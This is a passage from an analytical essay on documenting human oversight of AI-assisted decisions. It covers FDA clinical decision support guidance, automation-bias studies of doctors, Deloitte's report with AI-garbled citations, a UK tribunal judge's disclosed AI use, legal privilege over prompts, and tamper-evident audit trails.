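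In the migraine case, the doctor would see the guideline behind the ranking, the facts the program matched to it, and a warning that the record contained nothing about asthma. She could then ask the patient about it. Most of this information shows what supports the recommendation. The FDA also wants the doctor to understand how the software applied its logic to this patient, which is closer to explaining what caused the recommendation.

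The guidance is not binding, and a developer can meet the fourth condition in other ways. The condition concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, and does not require her to do it or to record a review. A developer could satisfy it with a clear screen and a good manual, even if every doctor prescribed the first drug on the list without reading either.

### Time pressure and opacity

The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, which leads to errors of commission, where a doctor follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. Prescribing propranolol because it tops the list would be an error of commission. The doctor would make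 an error of omission if she usually relied on the program to warn her about asthma and did not ask about it because no warning appeared.

According to examples in the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against certain software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems, but it does intend to oversee the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It likewise distinguishes advice on chronic low back pain from advice on acute back pain after an injury. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version dealt with urgency under the third condition, and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

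The examples concern the urgency of the medical decision, not how much time the doctor has. Migraine prevention isn't urgent, so the program could qualify for the exclusion even though a doctor with eight minutes for each appointment has no time to open the guideline.

Opaque software can still meet the condition. The FDA expects an adequate plain-language account however complex the software is, and whether or not its workings are proprietary. Software fails the condition if a doctor can't understand the basis for its recommendation. In one example from the guidance, a heart-risk program would remain a regulated device because it uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

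A language model is harder to classify. Its developer can display the guidelines it cites, but may struggle to describe how its training data represent migraine patients or how it applied its logic to this particular patient. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, although the FDA mentions AI techniques as one approach that a developer might have to summarise.

### When the explanation reveals the fault

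The fourth condition assumes that a professional who can see the basis will notice when it is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

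Participants first saw two vignettes without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six with AI predictions based on the patient's chest X-ray. Three predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

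| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up the loss.

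These heatmaps gave doctors an unusually good chance to notice the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age, when the model should have relied on the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to see that the model was behaving incorrectly, but that this was "surprisingly not the case". An explanation can accurately show how a model works and still fail as a safeguard, because the reader has to recognise what it means and act on it.

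The study was a web survey, and its software would be a device under the FDA's first condition because it analysed X-rays. The study therefore tests the assumption behind the exclusion, not software that would qualify for it. But later work on medical images also gives little reason to think visual explanations add much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding visual explanations raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

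Experience does not fully protect doctors from wrong AI suggestions either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists.

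### Wrong advice from language models

Language models add fluent prose to the prediction. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the model's original recommendations, while the other got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

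Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covered all six vignettes, but the advice was faulty in only three. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the vignettes with faulty advice would be about 28 points.

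Doctors could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of those in both groups did. Training and free choice did not prevent the harm, although the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

#### Citations as the basis

The FDA's fourth condition relies heavily on sources, and a doctor can check a source more easily than a heatmap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors used CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

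Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions, as they corrected 110 of their own errors and turned 23 correct answers into wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

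So doctors used the sources to judge the advice, and this usually helped them. They adopted correct advice in 77% of cases when they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% otherwise. But they lost most of their resistance to wrong advice when a source appeared to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the supporting sources, so part of the pattern may have another cause. Doctors who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the source more generously. The figures for wrong advice are also based on only 48 decisions.

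#### Step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence that explanations help comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those without AI by 12.2 percentage points and than those with the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points.

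Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the lists. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when it came with almost none. The reasoning's advantage over the plain diagnosis seems to have come mostly from cases where the model was right. Radiologists were at least as willing to follow correct advice when it came with reasoning, and the model was right slightly more often when it reasoned, in 80% of cases compared with 75%.

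The lists produced the worst results. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% to 80% of the time. This casts doubt on the FDA's third condition, which treats a list of options as a sign that software supports a doctor's judgement rather than directing it. The first diagnosis was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, so the evidence is limited. Still, it is a reason not to assume that doctors have weighed the alternatives just because the screen displayed them.

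Other studies are less favourable to written reasoning. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased model output greatly reduced the benefit to doctors, and that adding a chain of thought did not restore it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Explanations appear to improve average results when the model is usually right, but there is much less evidence that they help doctors reject its mistakes.

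### Changes to the screen that reduced errors

A warning about the specific case may work better than more explanation. In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of the six. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

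The result is promising, but the trial is still a preprint and the researchers had planted the errors. Planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes language models make naturally, which several models may share. A doctor could also come to rely on the traffic light as uncritically as on the original advice. If a hospital adopts this design, its log needs to include the colour the doctor saw, because a green light beside wrong advice would help explain why she accepted it.

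Software can also withhold a prediction when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong predictions but led to more missed cases of disease. A warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which warnings made participants less likely to take on an AI system's bias. The diseases, tissue samples and AI were all fictitious, so the effect on a working doctor is uncertain.

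### Whether having to justify a decision helps

Records might improve decisions as well as document them, if people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias*, using a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants showed less automation bias when the researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

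*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a less encouraging result for professional pilots. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation did better, but the researchers found this only after looking back through the data. It may simply mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. If so, requiring every doctor to sign for her decision would not make careless doctors more careful.

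Wider research on accountability explains why the results vary. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments in which accountability reduced bias, had no effect or made it worse. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares more about accuracy and how people reached the decision than about a particular outcome.

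A hospital can hold the migraine doctor accountable for the outcome, which is whether the patient had an asthma attack, or for the process, which is whether she checked for asthma before prescribing. Outcome accountability can reward luck, because an unchecked prescription would not harm many patients. It can also make a doctor defend a failing treatment because admitting the failure would count against her. Process accountability avoids these problems, but it can lead her to complete a checklist without thinking.

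It also matters when doctors are asked for their reasons and who will read them. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises earlier work by Tetlock, in which people who expected to answer to someone whose views they didn't know tried to anticipate objections, whereas people who had to account for a decision that had already gone badly tended to look for ways to justify it. A hospital that asks for reasons only after a complaint is therefore likely to get a defence of the decision. Asking earlier may not help much if the doctor knows that her managers bought the software and want her to follow it, because people tend to shift towards a view that they know their audience holds.

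In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The National Academies also describe accountability as "no panacea" in a chapter on intelligence analysis. None of the language-model trials above appears to have varied whether doctors had to justify their answers, so the effect of requiring this with current AI remains an open question. The case for documenting a doctor's reasons depends mainly on what a later reader can learn from them, though documenting them may also improve her decisions.

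### What to record

The migraine doctor could record her decision in several ways. Each entry below would take only a line in the patient's file.

| Entry | What a later reader learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "AI recommendation reviewed by clinician" | Someone approved an output | Whether she read anything except the name of the drug |
| "Program had no data on asthma. Asked patient: diagnosed in childhood" | Which gap she noticed and how she filled it | What she would have prescribed without the program |
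| Saved before the list appeared: "Amitriptyline. Avoid propranolol, asthma" | She reached this view without the program | Whether she then considered the program's advice |
| "Propranolol declined: asthma, see clinic letter. Amitriptyline prescribed" | Why she rejected the advice, and where to confirm the reason | Whether she checks the advice that she accepts |

The first entry would also be true of most doctors in the experiments who followed wrong advice, since they presumably did review it in some sense. A named check is better evidence because it records a fact that the program did not have and that someone else can confirm. A reasoned override shows that the doctor was able and willing to disagree at least once.

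The record shows what the AI changed only if the doctor saves her own judgement before seeing the output. In the study of CORA, the researchers could count 23 harmful reversals only because every doctor had answered first. From the final answers alone, they could have calculated the accuracy of 82.6% but could not have separated the doctors' own errors from those that CORA had introduced. A hospital that saved first judgements could make the same count for its own staff once it knew the correct diagnoses. The software should timestamp and lock the first judgement before displaying the advice, since a doctor could otherwise write it afterwards.

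#### Whether judging first wastes the advice

Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors most before they had formed a hypothesis, and hardly at all afterwards. If that holds generally, a hospital that makes doctors commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion would document their decisions better but provide worse care. Tetlock said in an interview that people think more critically when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said, which may explain why suggestions help less once doctors have a hypothesis. In the CORA study, the doctor was wrong and the assistant right in 171 decisions, and the doctor kept the wrong answer in 61 of them.

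However, those doctors still improved by almost 12 points after answering first. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. On this evidence, the loss from judging first is probably small. A hospital can reduce it further by never counting a change of mind as an error in itself.

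#### Time and formulaic text

If a first judgement takes 20 seconds to type and a doctor uses the software for 30 patients a day, she spends ten minutes a day on these entries, which is longer than one of her eight-minute appointments. Using the advice may also take time. *AI Consilium* cites a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. It makes sense to require first judgements where a wrong decision could do serious harm, and in a sample of routine cases. If a decision is urgent, the doctor may have to write her reasons afterwards, and the entry should show when she wrote it.

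Hospitals often ask for a reason only when a doctor rejects a recommendation. This saves time, but it makes agreeing easier than refusing. A doctor might need one click to prescribe propranolol and a written sentence to refuse it. Automation bias also favors accepting the recommendation. Having doctors briefly record what they checked before accepting advice, at least for drugs with serious risks, would make the effort more equal.

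Any required text can become formulaic. A doctor who has to explain 30 decisions a day will soon have a sentence that fits all of them, such as "AI output considered alongside clinical judgement". A menu of override reasons is quicker but may not include the real reason, as allegedly happened with the student lender's refusal notices in Massachusetts. A hospital can look for formulaic notes by comparing entries across patients. If a doctor's note would fit the next patient's file just as well, it contains no evidence that she checked this patient's case. "Asked about asthma" could also become a habit, but a reviewer can check it against the patient's answer and the clinic letter.

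## A consultancy report and a tribunal decision that used AI

A hospital can compare a doctor's notes across many patients, but a consultancy's client or a party to a court case usually sees only one finished document. If the writer used AI and didn't mention it, the reader has no particular reason to look for the mistakes AI makes. In 2025 an Australian government department learned from a journalist that a report it had paid for cited invented sources, and the firm explained its use of AI only afterwards. A British judge was much more open, describing his use of AI in the decision itself, but neither he nor the firm left a record showing how anyone had checked the AI's output.

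### Deloitte's review of a welfare system

In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte Australia to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that can suspend or cut people's unemployment payments if they miss appointments or don't meet other requirements. The fee was about A$440,000, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

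DEWR paid Deloitte for assurance that the system followed the law, but Deloitte concluded that it could not provide this. The corrected version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) identifies a lack of traceability as the main cause of the system's problems. The department had a list of more than 370 business rules but had not consistently linked them to legislation or policy. To explain a decision about one person, staff had to reverse-engineer it from the IT system.

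Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. Emails that DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law show that, three days earlier, an official had sent the firm a list of twelve formatting problems in the footnotes and references. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The official had looked closely at the footnotes, but none of the listed problems concerned whether the cited works existed.

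Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, was the first to expose the false references in the consultancy report. On 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four of them. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford confirmed that she had not written two books cited under her name, one of which appeared in six footnotes. The report also cited a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for a real one by Terry Carney.

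Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper reported an error in the main text. The report quoted a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about the earlier Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. The report attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of her order, but the order had no such paragraphs and did not contain those words.

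In a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained how its staff had used AI. DEWR had agreed to let them use a language model inside DEWR's computing environment to help analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house tool, to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to complete and format citations.

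Deloitte also claimed in the letter that it had told DEWR what caused the errors. Correspondence released by DEWR (2025) shows that its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, disputed this. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, just over a fifth of the fee, partly because the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. HCAMag reports that Deloitte withdrew its claim to have explained the errors on 12 September. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says the firm agreed to a partial refund.

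### What readers of the first version could not know

In July a careful reader could have discovered that the books were invented by searching a library catalogue. But she had no way to know that AI had completed the citations and shortened the summary of *Amato*. With that information, she would have known where to look.

She also could not have known about the AI use that DEWR had approved. The June version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion to the report, lists interviews, a technical evaluation and a literature review among its methods, but no AI tool. The corrected report discloses that Deloitte used the model GPT-4o to help assess whether the system's code could be mapped to business requirements. This use of AI may matter more than the footnotes, because it concerns the review's main finding. To test that finding, a reader would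 want to know which code the model examined, what output it produced and how the reviewers confirmed it, but the sentence disclosing the tool includes none of these details.

The corrected report also leaves out the use of AI that caused the errors. It mentions only the GPT-4o tool, according to HCAMag, and its update note gives only "errors" as the reason for the corrections. Readers who saw only this version might conclude that AI analysed the code and people invented the footnotes. They would have to read the released letters to learn otherwise.

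Deloitte's letters conflict over what checking took place. On 2 September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies, but had missed some errors. On 14 October its chief executive apologised in a letter and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). If staff had recorded who checked each footnote at the time, the record would have shown which account was right.

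### Whether the findings were unaffected

Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations. This is convincing for the main finding, which is supported by evidence that does not depend on the academic footnotes. Officials told the reviewers that no comprehensive document linked the legislation to the IT system, and the reviewers examined the department's records and code.

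The claim is less secure for parts of the report that rely on academic work, such as its comparison with modern approaches to compliance. Testing it would mean finding the sentence each false reference supported, then checking whether that sentence had any other support and whether a recommendation depended on it. In its letter of 26 September, Deloitte listed the kinds of edits it had made and said they changed none of the findings, but it did not include this check.

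Some of the errors look like garbled versions of real references. The original report cited a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", and the corrected one cites a speech by Justice Melissa Perry on the same date. The original also gave the right journal, volume and year for Carney's article but the wrong title. These errors fit Deloitte's explanation that staff had real sources and that AI garbled the citations.

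The Adams reference is harder to explain in this way. Deloitte replaced an article about social security with one from a different journal and year about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. It also added a second work by other authors. In all six footnotes that cited Crawford's nonexistent book, Deloitte proposed the same book chapter in its place. The original footnotes cited pages between 45 and 125, but the corrected report gives 232 as the chapter's first page, so those page numbers could not have come from it.

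Rudge objected that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more real ones, which suggested that the original claims had not rested on any particular evidence. The replacements don't prove this, since a well-established claim can have many sources. But a reference that Deloitte found in September shows only that the claim has support, not what the consultants relied on when they wrote the report.

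Deloitte may have better evidence. It told the Department of Finance that staff had given the AI tool a complete source list and the draft citations. If that list survives, it would show which works the consultants had, but Deloitte did not include it in the letter.

The citations in the September version of the report were done manually, according to HCAMag, but DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

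### A judge who disclosed his use of AI

On 22 August 2025, the UK's First-tier Tribunal released a tax decision that Judge Christopher McNall had prepared with AI. *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) concerns eleven appeals against HMRC, the UK's tax authority, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC to hand over more documents, and McNall granted part of their request.

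He explained in a closing section that he had used Copilot Chat, a Microsoft tool available to judges on a private system, "principally" to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he wrote that he had weighed the arguments and framed the order entirely himself.

McNall gave several reasons why this was proper. A 2024 practice direction encourages tribunals to make full use of tools that help them produce decisions quickly, and the judiciary's April 2025 guidance on AI provides for the private tool. The case also suited AI because it was a procedural dispute that he could decide from written submissions, without hearing witnesses or judging anyone's honesty.

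#### What an appellant can check

McNall lists the five submissions he considered. The parties wrote these submissions, so an appellant can check his account of her arguments against what she wrote. For instance, he refused to order disclosure of HMRC's correspondence with foreign tax authorities, partly because such exchanges are confidential, but he noted the taxpayers' point that a court can sometimes order their disclosure. The taxpayers can therefore see that he was aware of this argument, whatever the AI summary contained.

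But if a summary had omitted another argument and the decision had not mentioned it either, the appellant could not have told whether the judge thought the argument unimportant or never saw it. McNall does not say whether he read all five submissions in full, which is how the auditor in the board-minutes example guards against omissions. He also does not reproduce the prompts or summaries, or say whether he found any mistakes. The word "principally" allows for other uses that he does not describe.

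In the same decision, McNall considered HMRC's explanation that its papers had moved between many offices and that it no longer had all of them. He wrote that an assertion in a submission "is not evidence". His statement that he checked the summaries is also an assertion, though the comparison is a little unfair because HMRC had an interest in the outcome and he did not. He also points out that judges don't generally have to describe their preparatory work.

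The best argument in the judge's favour is that he volunteered the information when the parties could still use it to seek permission to appeal, whereas the Deloitte correspondence became public only after an outsider had found the errors. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025) calls the case an interesting example of how judges may approach AI. A judge who discloses AI use may attract more criticism than one who stays silent, which would discourage disclosure.

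A short disclosure is also easy to misread. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first published UK ruling of its kind. The title suggests that AI drafted the ruling, but McNall wrote only that he had treated the AI's summaries as a first draft.

People affected by official decisions may struggle even to find out whether AI was involved. Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* describes how a Mr Elsbury asked HMRC in December 2023 whether it had used AI. He suspected it had because its letters rejecting claims for research tax credits had similar wording. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny it, and in 2025 a tribunal ordered it to answer.

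### Disclosing AI use and verifying its output

Disclosing that AI was used lets a reader know that a document may contain certain kinds of error. With a record of how someone verified the output, the reader can also see which errors that person looked for and what they found. Lawyers' professional duties depend much more on verification than on disclosure.

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that US states adapt into binding ones. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence, according to the text quoted in Vaquill's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task.

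The duty of candour to courts requires lawyers to correct false citations and misleading arguments, even if AI produced them. Under the duty of supervision, a firm's managers must set policies on AI and ensure staff are trained. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had both policies and training, so a firm also needs evidence that people followed the policies.

The opinion requires lawyers to tell clients about AI only in some circumstances, such as when the client asks or the output will influence a significant decision in the case. Lawyers who disclose that they used ChatGPT must still verify its output and are responsible for any false citation. Katten's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* comments that the opinion may raise as many questions as it answers. Lawyers must still decide how much checking is "appropriate".

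British courts have also focused on checking AI output. In *Ayinde* (2025), the Divisional Court in England criticised lawyers who had failed to check legal arguments produced by AI, according to ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case*. The Upper Tribunal later referred to that ruling in the case of Mr Gunnarsson, who represented himself and cited three tribunal decisions that did not exist. HMRC discovered this when it tried to find them. ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* notes that the *Ayinde* guidance is equally relevant to tribunals.

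In January 2026 the First-tier Tribunal dealt with a less obvious error in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026). Elden's written argument relied on five cases, but AI had summarised them and nobody had properly checked the summaries. The judge found the summaries incorrect or misleading and the cases irrelevant, according to the law firm CMS, but she refused HMRC's request to throw out the appeal.

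Elden's argument and the *Evans* decision both used AI summaries of legal documents. The statement "AI summarised these documents" would have been true of both, so readers could not have used it to decide which summaries to trust.

A record of verification should therefore specify what the person checked. For a citation, there are at least four separate questions.

| Question | An error it could reveal |
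|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Deloitte's references to two books by Crawford |
| Are the author, title, date and page right? | The wrong title for Carney's article |
| Do the quoted words appear in it? | The invented quotation from *Amato* |
| Does it support the claim? | The misleading case summaries in *Elden* |

The last question can require judgement. The journalist suggested that Carney's article argued against the position Deloitte had cited it to support. Deloitte called this criticism "misguided", because a more flexible IT system would address Carney's concern about rigid rules. A checker could record the passage behind their answer and let the reader decide.

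DEWR's own check of the footnotes shows both the difficulty and the value of such a record. In an August 2025 spreadsheet, the department marked each reference "accurate" or "review required". It marked as accurate two citations that placed the same Carney article in different journals. It also questioned the number of an ombudsman's report in one footnote and accepted the same number in another. An outsider can find these slips because the department saved its result for each footnote, often with a link to the source, instead of recording only that all references had been checked.

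IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes 2026 guidance for staff at Australia's Department of Finance. Which AI tool they may use depends on the sensitivity of the data, not on the task. This protects confidential information, but a similar rule would probably not have prevented Deloitte's errors, because a list of published books is hardly sensitive.

### Whether to keep every prompt

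Keeping every prompt and output would make decisions easier to check later, but it can also give an opponent evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Suppose the tax adviser had asked the model for the strongest argument that her client's payment was not deductible. That would be a sensible way to test her advice, but an opponent could present the prompt as proof that she doubted it.

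US law protects such material in two main ways. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. In February 2026, two federal trial courts considered how these protections apply to AI and reached different results.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant facing fraud charges had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare material about his defence and later shared it with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, ruled that prosecutors could use it. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that its terms of service gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He also found that the material was not work product, because the lawyers had not directed the defendant to prepare it. He left open whether the result would be different if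 they had.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over records of her use of AI in the case. He treated the records as work product, which can lose its protection if it is shown to an opponent. He reasoned that AI programs are tools, not people, so typing something into ChatGPT did not amount to showing it to an opponent.

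The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Warner was preparing her own case, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without their direction. Attorney–client privilege also requires stricter confidentiality than work-product protection, which a person usually loses only by making disclosure to an opponent more likely. But neither ruling binds other courts, so a firm cannot safely assume that its prompts are protected.

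Many professionals could not claim privilege anyway. The UK Supreme Court held in 2013 that legal advice privilege does not extend to tax advice from accountants, although tax law gives advisers' papers some separate protection. Public bodies may also have to disclose documents under freedom of information law, as happened with the Deloitte letters.

These risks are a good reason to keep selective records, but not to keep none. Auditors already accept that they need not document every preliminary thought. The list of sources that Deloitte's staff gave the AI tool might be the best evidence for the firm's claim that real research supported the report. A note that someone opened a case, read paragraph 9 and confirmed a quotation would rarely embarrass a firm that had to disclose it.

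A firm can keep the prompts and outputs that contributed to its conclusion, and the record of verification, and delete the rest on a fixed schedule. If it wants to use AI in a legal dispute, its lawyers should direct that work and keep it separate from the ordinary file. Once the firm expects a dispute, it must stop deleting relevant material, because a court can penalise it for destroying evidence.

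## A design for recording AI involvement, with one complete record

A firm that keeps the prompts, outputs and checks behind its conclusions may later have to show that nobody has edited these records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design for this, in which one chronological log holds technical events, such as a change of model, and the human decisions that authorised them. Many organisations already have this information, but in separate software logs, configuration files and emails.

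### What the audit trail contains

The design has three layers. Small programs attached to the firm's existing software capture events, a store keeps them in order and accepts only additions, and tools let an auditor search and verify them. The events cover a system's whole life, from its training data to incidents after release.

| Stage | Examples of events | What a later reader can establish |
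|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model | Start and end of training, evaluation results | Which data and tests lay behind a version |
| Deployment | Release, change to the prompt template or settings, return to an older version | What was live on a given date |
| Operation | Details of requests and responses, an incident | When people used the system, and what went wrong |
| Human decisions | Approval, risk waiver, attestation | Who authorised a step, why, and on what conditions |

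A risk waiver is permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for instance that an evaluation was complete.

Every event has an identifier, a time, a type, the system and the person or program responsible, and a space for details. It also has identifiers for the model, the data set and the deployment, which link technical events to approvals. Suppose the bank in the restaurant example had changed its tool's prompt template two weeks before the alert. An investigator could search for the deployment's identifier and find the change, the latest test results and the approval together. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any release.

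Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library to show that the design is feasible. It takes little extra code to attach to common software for training models and serving their answers, and it includes a form for entering approvals, waivers and attestations. They report no measurements of speed and did not try the library in a working organisation. Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would give investigators the version, settings and approvals, but they would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer got that advice. Ojewale and colleagues accept that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

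The library's approvals are designed to cover data sets, models and releases, not an analyst's decision on an alert about one customer. The component that serves answers stores only a fingerprint of each answer and an optional short preview, so the full text has to be kept elsewhere.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) offers a vocabulary closer to the level of a single decision, with six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference (a model's output), decision and attestation. Each event links to the earlier ones it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence. The decision to escalate the restaurant alert would link to this year's deposits and last year's. Any link to the model's draft would need a label such as "rejected", or a reader could take the draft as support for escalating.

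### How a hash chain exposes a change

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Both designs use SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint *hᵢ* of each entry *eᵢ* also depends on the fingerprint before it:

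*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

A toy function shows the effect. It starts from 0 and, for each entry, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the bank logs this year's deposits, last year's deposits and the time of the escalation, 10:21. Someone later changes last year's deposits from $41,000 to $101,000 so that the increase looks ordinary.

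| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deposits this year | 108,000 | 324 | 324 |
| 2. Deposits last year | 41,000 | 197 | 377 |
| 3. Time of escalation | 1021 | 149 | 744 |

A verifier recalculates every fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. If the forger changes only the amount, entry 2 fails, because the stored 197 does not match 377. If she replaces 197 with 377, entry 3 fails, because the stored 149 depends on 197, so she has to recalculate every later fingerprint as well. She could easily cheat the toy function by changing the amount to $41,997, which also gives 197, but she could not find such an amount with SHA-256.

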